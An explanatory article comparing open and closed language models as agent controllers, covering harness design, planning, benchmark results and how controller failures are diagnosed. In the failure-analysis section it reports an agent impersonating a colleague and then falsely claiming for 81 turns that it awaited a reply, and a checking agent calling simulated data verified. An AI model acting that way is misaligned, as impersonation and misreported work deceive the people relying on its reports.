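# Open and Proprietary Language Models as Agent Controllers: The Planning Gap and Deployment Safety

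## What an agent controller does, and what makes a model open

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system in which such a model also acts, for example by searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. The model reads the result of each action and continues until it has finished the task. The agent controller is the model in that system that plans the work, assigns parts of it and decides the next step. Many papers call this role the "orchestrator".

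Agent developers can choose between two kinds of model for that role. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models, which run only on the company's servers or those of a licensed host. Other model developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. The strongest controllers so far have been closed, and downloadable models have reached the same level some months later.

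### The control loop

Suppose someone types a request for a restaurant near the central station, for eight people, on Saturday at one o'clock. One guest uses a wheelchair, another is allergic to nuts, the budget is $300, and the agent should make the booking. A controller would go about it roughly like this:

1. It reads the goal and the limits on it.
2. It splits the goal into parts: list the restaurants, check the entrances, check the menus, compare prices, book.
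3. It picks a tool or a subagent for the next part. A web search is enough for the list. Six long menus take more reading, so the controller starts three subagents (further model instances) and gives each of them two menus.
4. It reads the results. Two restaurants are suitable, but the booking page of the cheaper one shows no table at one.
5. It revises the plan and tries the other restaurant, which has a table.
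6. It combines the findings into one answer, with the booking, the likely bill and the kitchen's published information on nuts.
7. It stops, by writing that answer instead of requesting another action.

Steps 3 to 5 may repeat dozens of times. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, and stresses that the model needs external evidence at each step, such as a tool's output or the result of running code. Here that evidence comes from the booking page, without which the controller could only guess that a table was free.

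The software that runs the loop is fairly simple. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents one version in six phases. After setting up the instructions and tools, the software assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and examines the output. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then compresses the conversation if it has passed a size limit, and repeats the loop. The loop ends when the model gives an answer. Nearly everything in the restaurant example (splitting, choosing, revising, combining) happens in the phase that calls the model, which is why swapping the controller can change the result so much.

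Developers often add a stopping condition that the model does not control, such as a maximum number of rounds. Without one, a controller that never marks its task complete would keep running and costing money.

### Controller, subagents and harness

"Controller" refers to a role, not a type of model. The same model can be the controller in one call and a subagent in the next, and a developer can put an expensive controller in charge of cheap subagents. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the subagents in its research tool search in parallel, each with its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and condense their findings for the lead agent. The controller in the restaurant example therefore receives three short reports instead of the six menus. This saves space in its context window, but the controller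 has no way to detect that a subagent has left out a warning about nuts.

Some systems built from language models have no controller. Anthropic distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code. A program that always searches for restaurants, then reads their menus, then books a table may call a model at every step, but no model determines which step comes next.

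The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) assigns it many jobs, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run and when the run may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) tries to identify the parts every harness needs. One is the loop, since without it the system answers once and stops. Another is context management, since tool results pile up and the model's context window is limited.

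A harness does some of the controller's work when it drops old results, retries a failed step or tests an answer before accepting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all the reasoning to the model and execution, memory and logging to the harness, a division that works as a first approximation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of the overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, it didn't stop early, and the resets were "dead weight". A harness can therefore help one controller and do nothing for another, so any score for an agent measures the model and the harness together.

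### Planning in advance and planning step by step

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, write planning as a function that produces a sequence of actions:

p = (a₀, a₁, …, aₜ) = plan(E, g; Θ, P)

Here p is the plan, each a is an action, E is the environment, g is the goal, Θ is the model's parameters, and P is its prompt. An agent with a fixed plan computes this sequence once and then carries it out. An agent that replans step by step computes one or two actions, looks at the result, and computes again. The step-by-step style goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which prompts a model to alternate written reasoning with actions and adjust its plan as it goes.

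Planning the whole task in advance keeps the subtasks tied to the original goal, but one wrong step makes the plan fail unless there is a way to adjust it. Planning step by step copes better with surprises, but Huang and colleagues warn that on long tasks the model may drift away from what the user wanted.

The experimental results are mixed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) varies how many steps agents plan before acting, on tasks that involve calling tools to query data. Agents that wrote a full plan and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action. They also used fewer tokens, the word fragments that developers usually charge for. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, puts the saving at a factor of two to three.

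*PilotRL* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It trained a small Llama model for planning and ran it in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by about 15%. The agent also needed more steps, averaging 24.5 with an update every five steps, 18.2 with an update every two, and fewer still with an update every step.

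The right amount of replanning may depend on how predictable the environment is to the agent. A well-documented database mostly behaves as described, while an agent in a grid world finds out that a door is closed by walking up to it. Some of the drop in the *PilotRL* result may also come from running the model on a replanning schedule it was not trained for, since the method updates the plan at every step.

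For web-browsing agents, a plan's resemblance to a human plan is a poor guide to whether the agent can carry it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares agents' plans before and after one round of replanning. The new plans were less like the ones humans had written. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched perfectly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans, which they had made after seeing the websites.

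For many everyday jobs, a full plan with room for revision is probably enough. In the restaurant example, four of the five parts stay the same and only the booking changes.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

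"Open-source" is a stronger claim, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. It requires three things:

- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

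An open model requires more than released weights, but it does not always require releasing the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as an example of data that the law may forbid sharing, in which case a full description of the data is enough.

Almost no prominent model meets the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. The ten criteria printed beside that count come from the Initiative's older definition for ordinary software, whereas the data requirement is in its AI definition. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, covered 40 downloadable models and found that none qualified as open source.

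There are exceptions. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, both met the Initiative's definition when volunteers tested it on real models. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of its sample because they were not competitive with the others.

Governments have started to use finer labels. The Open Source Initiative (2026) worked with the G7 countries on a shared vocabulary, which their digital ministers approved in Paris on May 29. The G7 paper is not binding. It treats openness as a spectrum and names four grades:

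| G7 term | Weights | Training code | Training data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | Published | Published in full | None |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published | Published, or described where sharing is impossible | None |
| Open Weights AI | Published | Not required | Not required | None |
| Weights Available AI | Published | Not required | Not required | Some, such as a ban on commercial use |

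RedMonk found that its 40 models were split evenly between the bottom two rows. The difference matters to a company's lawyers, but it matters less to what someone can physically do with a controller, because a licence cannot prevent a forbidden use once the weights are on someone else's machine. In the broad sense, then, "open-weight" covers all four rows.

### The first comparisons, in 2023

The models in this part are long obsolete, but the results are worth knowing because people still discuss the planning gap in the terms they set.

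*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used a closed model, OpenAI's ChatGPT, as the controller and open specialist models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as its subagents. The system worked in four stages. ChatGPT turned the user's request into a list of tasks and marked which tasks needed the output of which others. It chose a model for each task from a shortlist of the most downloaded ones of the right type. The system ran the chosen models, in parallel where it could, and ChatGPT wrote up the results. For example, given a photograph and a request for a new picture of a girl reading in the same pose, ChatGPT had to schedule pose detection before image generation and pass the pose along. ChatGPT did most of the planning in advance, and the order of the four stages was fixed.

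The team then swapped the controller. Human experts judged the system on 130 requests, and it resolved 63% of them with GPT-3.5 as the controller. With the open models Vicuna-13b and Alpaca-13b, it resolved 16% and 7%. The gap in planning was smaller. Vicuna's plans passed the experts' basic check 79% of the time, against 91% for GPT-3.5, so most of Vicuna's failures must have come after it had produced a passable plan.

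In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison, running 27 models through eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a shopping site. They scaled the scores so that the average model got 1 in each environment. Commercial models averaged 2.15 overall and open ones 0.51. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the best open model, CodeLlama-34b, scored 0.96. GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of the household tasks, and no open model exceeded 12%. Each model worked alone, so the tests measured the loop of acting and revising but not delegation to subagents.

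Those numbers mix the effect of openness with the effect of model size. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test open models with more than 70 billion parameters, and the commercial developers did not disclose the sizes of their models, so nobody outside the companies could separate the two effects. Size did not fully explain the scores either, since Llama 2 scored 0.77 with 13 billion parameters and only 0.78 with 70 billion. The team attributed this small gain to too little training of the larger version.

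Openness and size are separate properties, and the habit of confusing them dates largely from this period. Some open-weight models now have trillions of parameters, more than any home computer can hold, while some closed models are small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends for easy, common questions because it is cheaper to run. The gap between a small open controller and the largest closed one is wide, but much of it may be due to size. The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

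## Comparing models in the controller's role

Shen and colleagues changed only the controller in HuggingGPT, replacing ChatGPT with Vicuna and keeping the same specialist models. In 2026, several teams ran a stricter version of this comparison on newer models. They disagree on how far open controllers trail closed ones, largely because they chose different models and defined good control differently.

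### The fixed-subagent test

Suppose two companies build the restaurant-booking agent, one around a closed controller and one around an open controller, and the first agent books more tables. Its controller may be better. But the first company may also have better subagents, a better search tool, a bigger budget, or a harness that retries failed bookings. A fair comparison rules these out:

1. Choose tasks that need dividing up and whose results a program can check.
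2. Give every controller the same pool of subagents, the same tools, the same harness and the same instructions.
3. Set the same limits on steps, time or money. For example, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, gave every agent 100 steps and two hours.
4. Stop the controller from doing the work itself.
5. Swap the controller and change nothing else.
6. Run one of the subagent models alone on the same tasks, to see whether having a controller helps at all.

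Step 4 is needed because, if the controller may read the six menus itself, a high score could just mean that it reads menus well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes away the controller's tools, forbids it to answer on its own and hides part of each task from it. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller see only text and only some of the files, so it has to send a subagent to look at a photograph or listen to a recording.

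A test that forces the controller to delegate can't measure how well it judges when to delegate. In everyday use, a good controller often does small jobs itself, because briefing a subagent takes time and money.

Identical instructions can also favor one model. A prompt developed while watching one model may suit that model best, just as Anthropic's context resets helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did nothing for Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of subagents probably matters too, since strong subagents can succeed with a vague instruction that weak ones would carry out badly. A fixed-subagent test therefore ranks controllers for one pool of subagents and one harness, and the order is likely to shift somewhat in a different system.

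### Why a general leaderboard is not enough

Most agent leaderboards score a model that both plans the work and carries it out. On *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% and the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. These scores are useful to someone who wants one model to do everything, but a developer who intends to give the coding to subagents needs to know whether GLM-4.6 plans badly or writes bad code, which the scores don't show.

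The order can also reverse. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models as controllers of the same seven subagents, which ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with at most 20 steps per run. The team built its 679 tasks backwards from known answers, generating the material that subagents would find on the way. One task, developed from a question about the birth date of a film's director, requires a vision agent to recognise the film, a second agent to look up the director, and a third to add the film to a playlist. Because the team knew what each step should produce, it could check the steps as well as the outcome.

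Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44.1% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.8%. The best open model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, completed 36.1%, more than any of the other eleven closed models. GPT-5 completed 11.7%, well below the open model GLM-4.6 at 30.1%, although most general rankings would put GPT-5 far above both GLM-4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, closed models completed 24.6% of the tasks and open models 22.1%, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points.

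Zhu and colleagues blame what they call the "Reasoning Trap", in which models that write out long private reasoning before each decision fill their context with it and lose track of the instructions and the subagents' reports. When GPT-5's reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, the model used about 69% fewer tokens, and its share of correct steps rose from 25% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also succeeded on fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1 (7.4% versus 29.7%).

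This probably explains only part of the difference. GPT-5 at low effort was still far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model and got 53% of its steps right. All models were also given the same prompts, which may have suited some much better than others.

Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right, at 60.8%, but completed only 29.3% of the tasks. Someone choosing a controller from these results would first need to decide whether a mostly correct run is useful to them.

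### SwarmBench

Gao and colleagues designed their test specifically for controllers. It has eight tasks with 50 samples each, 400 in all, in three groups:

- **Decomposition:** solving very hard mathematics problems, downloading a batch of files, and answering questions about more than 24 long documents.
- **Delegation:** reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt.
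- **Aggregation:** writing a long survey article, and filling in a table from web searches.

In the treasure hunt, the controller sits at a base on a 9-by-9 map that it can't see. It sends out scouts, which move fast and open chests, and carriers, which are slower and bring the chests back to the base. The score is the share of the chests' total value that reaches the base. If the controller sends too few carriers, the chests that its scouts open but nobody brings back don't count.

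All controllers had the same six cheap models available: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B, GLM-4.5-Air and Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. The controller received a short description of each model and selected which to use for what. In the table, the three group columns average the published task scores within each group, and the last column is the published average over all eight tasks.

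| Controller | Weights | Decomposition | Delegation | Aggregation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 73.2 | 32.5 | 43.4 | 50.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 56.1 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 43.51 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 53.5 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 40.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 55.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 40.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 57.1 | 27.4 | 34.4 | 40.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 53.6 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 38.63 |
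| Doubao Seed 1.8 | Closed | 49.0 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 35.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 39.6 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 33.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 38.7 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 32.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 37.4 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 25.15 |
| *GPT-5-mini, working alone* | Closed | 28.0 | 23.9 | 19.9 | 24.41 |

Three open models beat three of the five closed ones. The other two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lead the best open model by 9.9 and 2.9 points respectively, so most of the "planning gap" in this table comes from GPT-5.4.

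GPT-5.4 scored roughly 20 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B on each of the three decomposition tasks, which account for about three-quarters of its overall lead. The difference was about two points on reviewing papers and writing surveys. The open model was nearly as good at assigning roles and assembling the results, but clearly worse at dividing a large job into the right subtasks.

Qwen3-30B, a small open model that people might hope to run as a controller on their own hardware, is at the bottom of the table. With six models to direct, it scored less than a point more than GPT-5-mini scored alone. That advantage comes from mathematics, where Qwen3-30B reached 69%, better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the mathematics task, its average is 18.9 and GPT-5-mini's is 25.0. It was much worse at downloading files (21.7 against 45.7) and at reviewing papers. A weak controller can therefore make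 a system worse than having no controller. The mathematics result may also reflect a leak in the test, because a controller can solve part of a problem while writing instructions for its subagents.

Some of the benefit of using a controller comes from spending more money. On the survey-writing task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 alone and 40.5 as a controller. When Gao and colleagues let it spend as much alone as the whole team had spent, it scored 31.3. Roughly a third of the gain therefore came from the extra spending, and the rest came from dividing the work or from the other models in the pool.

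The team also had a language model read the run records and grade each controller from 0 to 100 on decomposition, delegation and aggregation, regardless of the task. GPT-5.4 was the strongest and most consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B formed a second tier, with Claude more even across the three skills and Qwen better at decomposition and delegation. Aggregation was the weakest skill overall, especially for the weaker models. The grades agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (correlations of 0.73 to 0.79). However, they reflect how sensible a run looked, which is less reliable evidence than the task scores.

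There are good reasons not to lean too hard on the exact numbers:

- Fifty samples per task is few. On a pass-or-fail task, a score of 64% from 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Gao and colleagues repeated some runs five times and found a spread of only 0.7 to 1.6 points, but those repeats used the same questions, so they don't show what a different set of questions would have done.
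- GPT-5.4's mathematics score was 82.97%. Fifty pass-or-fail questions can't produce that number, though 39 correct out of 47 can, so some samples may have dropped out.
- No controller scored above 11 on the treasure hunt or on finding the cause of a failure. These two tasks barely separate the models, and the delegation column mostly reflects the paper reviews.
- The closed models that lost to open ones were cheaper products, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team tested none of Anthropic's or Google's largest models.
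- All of the leading developers in the table have since released newer models.

The three best open models score within 0.32 points of each other, so their order is not meaningful. GPT-5.4's lead is large enough to take seriously.

### Newer models, and a different way of keeping score

Xiong and colleagues tested twelve controllers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 again, on 41 made-up office scenarios in law, medicine, engineering, business and science. Their subagents were always Google's open Gemma 4 models. A controller had to get through 258 rounds of questions while new files kept arriving, and a program checked every answer. The score combines the result with how the controller managed its team:

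score = tasks completed × (T + R + W + M) / 4

T is the share of granted tools that the subagents used. R is the share of subagents that did not receive editing tools for a read-only job. W is the share of granted files that the subagents opened, and M is how often the controller picked the right kind of model for images and sound. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds and averaged 80.6% on these four management measures, for a combined score of 0.744 × 0.806, or 60.0%.

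That was the highest score, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 53.8%, GPT-5.5 with 51.0%, and the best open model, GLM-5.2, with 50.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48.5%, a gap of about one point compared with seven in SwarmBench. Either GPT-5.4's big lead came partly from those eight tasks, or the newer test measures something GPT-5.4 is less exceptional at.

GLM-5.2 completed more rounds than GPT-5.5, 171 against 164, but ranked lower because it gave its subagents more tools than they needed. A company that only cares about finished work might rank GLM-5.2 above GPT-5.5, but excess permissions matter if a subagent goes wrong. Every controller was bad at limiting them. Even Claude Fable 5's subagents opened fewer than half of the files it had given them access to.

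As in Gao and colleagues' table, one closed model, here Claude Fable 5, stands out, and the best open models score in the same range as the other closed ones. But Claude Fable 5 was expensive: the controller accounted for $92.80 of the test's total cost, compared with $22.90 for GLM-5.2 and $1.70 for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 46.4%.

Open models appear to lead in an October 2026 comparison by Ding and colleagues, who tested two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and six open ones on 166 office tasks. The team also ran versions that received the correct delegation plan in advance, which a real system would not have. Excluding those versions, open models took the top six places, and GLM-5.3 came first with 24.6%.

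That index measures how much a model gains from delegating, compared with the same model working alone. Here the controller may do everything itself, and annotators had marked 77 of the tasks as ones where it should. For each task on which it did delegate, the team compared success, speed and cost with the solo run. The part for success is:

U = S_team / (S_team + S_alone)

The index averages scores for success, speed and cost, then multiplies the result by how closely the controller's delegations matched the annotators' plan. A model that succeeds 20% of the time alone and 40% with subagents gets a success score of 67%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time either way gets 50%, although it is twice as likely to finish the job with subagents. If all three scores are near 50%, a total of 24.6% means that about half of the delegations matched.

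So the ranking is not evidence that GLM-5.3 is a better controller than GPT-5.6 Sol in absolute terms. It is still useful to a buyer because it shows that most of the open models succeeded more often and finished faster with subagents, though at a higher cost, while the two closed models cost more and did worse with them. Kimi K3 was the only model that improved on success, speed and cost together, but it may have had an advantage because its developer, Moonshot AI, also made the harness, Kimi-Code.

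### Where to put the stronger model

A developer with a limited budget often has to choose between a strong controller with weak subagents and a weak controller with strong ones. The fixed-subagent test can't show which is better because it varies only the controller. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) varied both the controller and the subagents.

The system manages the energy use of buildings. A user might ask how a more efficient cooling system and a 20 kWh battery would affect a building's cost and comfort. The controller then divides the work among 11 specialist agents, which have 72 tools between them for changing the building's settings, running simulations and comparing results. The team wrote 53 test cases and tried the same five models as controller and as specialists, which gives 25 pairings. They ran every case with each pairing and each of three ways of organising the work,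 for a total of 3,975 runs.

The way the team labelled its models is important:

| Size label | Model | Parameters | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | GPT-4o-mini | Not published | OpenAI's servers |
| Extra large | Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | Own computer |
| Large | Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | Own computer |
| Medium | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Own computer |
| Small | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Own computer |

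The "strong" controller in this study is a cheap closed model from 2024. The open models are all small by current standards, so the results don't show how well the best open models would perform as controllers.

Within that range, the controller mattered much more than the specialists. With GPT-4o-mini as the controller, accuracy could exceed 90% even with very small specialists and the worst way of organising the work. With a weak controller, better specialists improved accuracy little, because a capable specialist cannot help if the controller gives it the wrong subtask. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a developer should spend on the controller first.

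Larger open models did not always perform better. The 4-billion-parameter model failed completely in 49.3% of its runs, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 30-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than the 9-billion one. Jiang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the computer struggled to run the larger model, causing timeouts and crashes. Those failures would be due to hardware rather than poor planning.

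The way the team organised its work made a large difference to how often it chose the right tools. In the one-stage version, the controller received the full technical descriptions of all the tools and wrote a complete plan in one go. In the two-stage version, it first chose tools from a short list and then saw the details of only those. In the decentralised version, it set goals and left the choice of tools to the specialists. Averaged over all pairings of controllers and specialists, the teams chose the right tools 22% of the time in the one-stage version, 69% in the two-stage version and 64% in the decentralised version.

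These averages allow a rough estimate of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the other four controllers. The four published accuracy measures average about 26% for the one-stage version. If GPT-4o-mini's pairings scored at least 90%, the others averaged only about 10%. The same calculation for the two-stage version puts the others at a little over 60%. Changing the harness while keeping the same models therefore removed more than half of the gap. A test that runs every model in one poorly designed harness can make weak controllers look much further behind than they would in a better one.

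I am less confident about the absolute scores, and anyone planning a real building system should be too. Jiang and colleagues counted how many of the expected tools, agents and steps appeared in a run, so calling unnecessary tools didn't lower an agent's tool accuracy. The measures also don't check whether the building manager got the right answer.

### Plans on paper

All of these tests score a system in action. In *ADRA-Bank*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead graded only the plans that models wrote for academic research. They turned each of 200 published papers in ten fields into an open research question. For each question, experts wrote a plan of five to ten subtasks that followed the paper's structure. Each model then wrote its own plan from the question alone, and GPT-4o compared the two plans subtask by subtask.

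The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if most of a model's subtasks are relevant and they cover most of the expert's plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best closed planner with 28.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest with 24.1. The best open model scored 18.8.

Guo and colleagues describe this as a significant gap between closed and open models. But that best open model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the others were smaller, down to 1 billion parameters. Much larger open models existed at the time. Because the study compares large commercial models with open models that fit on a laptop, it mixes openness with size, as AgentBench did. It is a little surprising that an 8-billion-parameter model came within about five points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

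Low scores don't necessarily mean bad plans, either. In one published example, the question is how smart bioelectronic materials could help with regenerative medicine. The expert's plan includes explaining how a particular chemical group bonds to wet tissue, a detail from the source paper that nobody could guess from the question. A model could therefore write a workable plan and get little credit for it. Agreement with a human plan was also a poor guide to success for web-browsing agents.

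Comparing open models with each other gives better evidence about the effect of size. In Gao and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-397B scored 15.5 points more than Qwen3-30B, a wider gap than the 9.9 points between GPT-5.4 and the best open model. The larger Qwen is also from a newer generation, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. Age may matter a good deal. Qwen3-30B was close to useless as a controller in that test, but the newer Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the same size, was competitive in Xiong and colleagues' test. It scored 46.4%, the same as the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro and only four points less than GLM-5.2.

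## Finding out why a controller's plan fails

A benchmark score gives the share of tasks a controller fails, but to fix the system, a developer also needs to know the cause. Two controllers can have the same score even though one writes bad plans and the other writes good plans but doesn't follow them. In long tasks, even a rare fault is worth finding, because each extra step is another chance for it to occur.

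### How small errors add up

If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p³².

| Success per step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Controllers that get 98% and 99% of steps right would look almost identical in a test of single steps, but the second completes the whole task 20 percentage points more often. Even a controller that gets 99% of steps right is more likely to fail than succeed once a task reaches 69 steps.

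These figures assume that no error is ever repaired. Suppose instead that the 95% controller notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and 0.988³² is about 68%. A controller that makes five times as many errors as the 99% one nearly catches up with it by checking its work.

Noticing 80% of errors is optimistic for a small open model. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps in two tests of multi-turn tool use, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra. At that rate, the 95% controller would complete 27% of the 32-step tasks.

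In real runs, an agent is more likely to get a step wrong if the previous step was wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on open and closed models. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

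If each step depended only on the one before, the software figures would imply that about 95% of all steps are right, as in the first row of the table, but that errors cluster. A run would have a 38% chance of containing no errors in 32 steps (0.97³²), twice the chance if errors were independent. The other runs would average two or three errors each, often in consecutive steps. *The Horizon Gap* describes a starker pattern, in which runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

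Clumping alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce many errors anyway. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offers some better evidence. When researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history, its later accuracy fell. The 2025 paper also estimates that roughly 20% of ordinary agent failures look like this on a test of general research questions, 33% on a shopping site and 48% in a simulated household.

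How often an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. The software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes in their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages revealed them.

### Reading the log

The restaurant booking can go wrong in at least five ways, even if every tool works.

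| Failure | In the restaurant example | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong split | One subagent books while another is still checking the entrance for steps | A subtask starts before the result it needs exists, or part of the goal appears in no subtask |
| Plan not followed | The plan includes checking the entrance, but nobody does | Planned steps with no matching action, or actions in the wrong order |
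| Poor next step after a surprise | There is no table at one, and the controller requests the same table again | An error or unexpected result, then a repeated or unrelated action |
| Lost context | The $300 limit disappears from later instructions | An early fact or limit that later steps omit or contradict |
| Badly combined results | A subagent reports nuts in the sauce, and the final answer calls the menu safe | Correct reports followed by an answer that doesn't match them |

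A bad split does more harm when it leaves out a dependency between subtasks than when it adds an unnecessary one. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) points out that an unnecessary dependency makes one subagent wait for another, which takes extra time but doesn't affect correctness. A missing dependency, in the example, could leave the group with a booking at a restaurant that one guest can't enter.

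Loops are harder to assign because either the controller or a subagent can cause them. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) assigns the fault to the controller if it keeps sending the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the subagent if it keeps failing while the controller tries sensible new approaches.

An agent that seems to have lost context often had the information and didn't use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, so a larger context window would not have helped.

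In one reported case from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, but no response, including replanning, fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop recurred in another form. Combining results failed in a similar way. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Gao and colleagues also graded controllers lowest on combining results.

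Reading logs this closely takes a long time, so developers often ask another model to do it, which is risky. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, four closed and two open, to find the first mistake in each run. The highest success rates were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also finds that models are worse at locating the first error in the longest runs, and that accuracy generally drops more for smaller open models.

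Controllers' mistakes may be especially easy to miss. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), failures in hand-built agent systems cluster in the early steps, where the controller plans and assigns the work, and early failures are the hardest to trace. This difficulty is also a reason to treat Wang and colleagues' figures as rough, since they used Claude to annotate the runs and no human checked its work. Claude's choice was within one step of the human's in 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels.

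### Plans that the agent does not follow

Logs can suggest a cause, but an experiment is needed to confirm it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, separated writing a plan from carrying it out. They ran three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B) on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and real software bugs, under three conditions:

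1. The agent acts step by step with no written plan.
2. The agent writes a plan, which then sits in its prompt while it acts step by step as before.
3. The agent chooses one of four kinds of plan, and the harness enforces it.

The four kinds were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that tries several plans and keeps the best result.

In the second condition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs on the household tasks, the software bugs and one of the web tests, and in 42% to 68% of runs on the other web test. They followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

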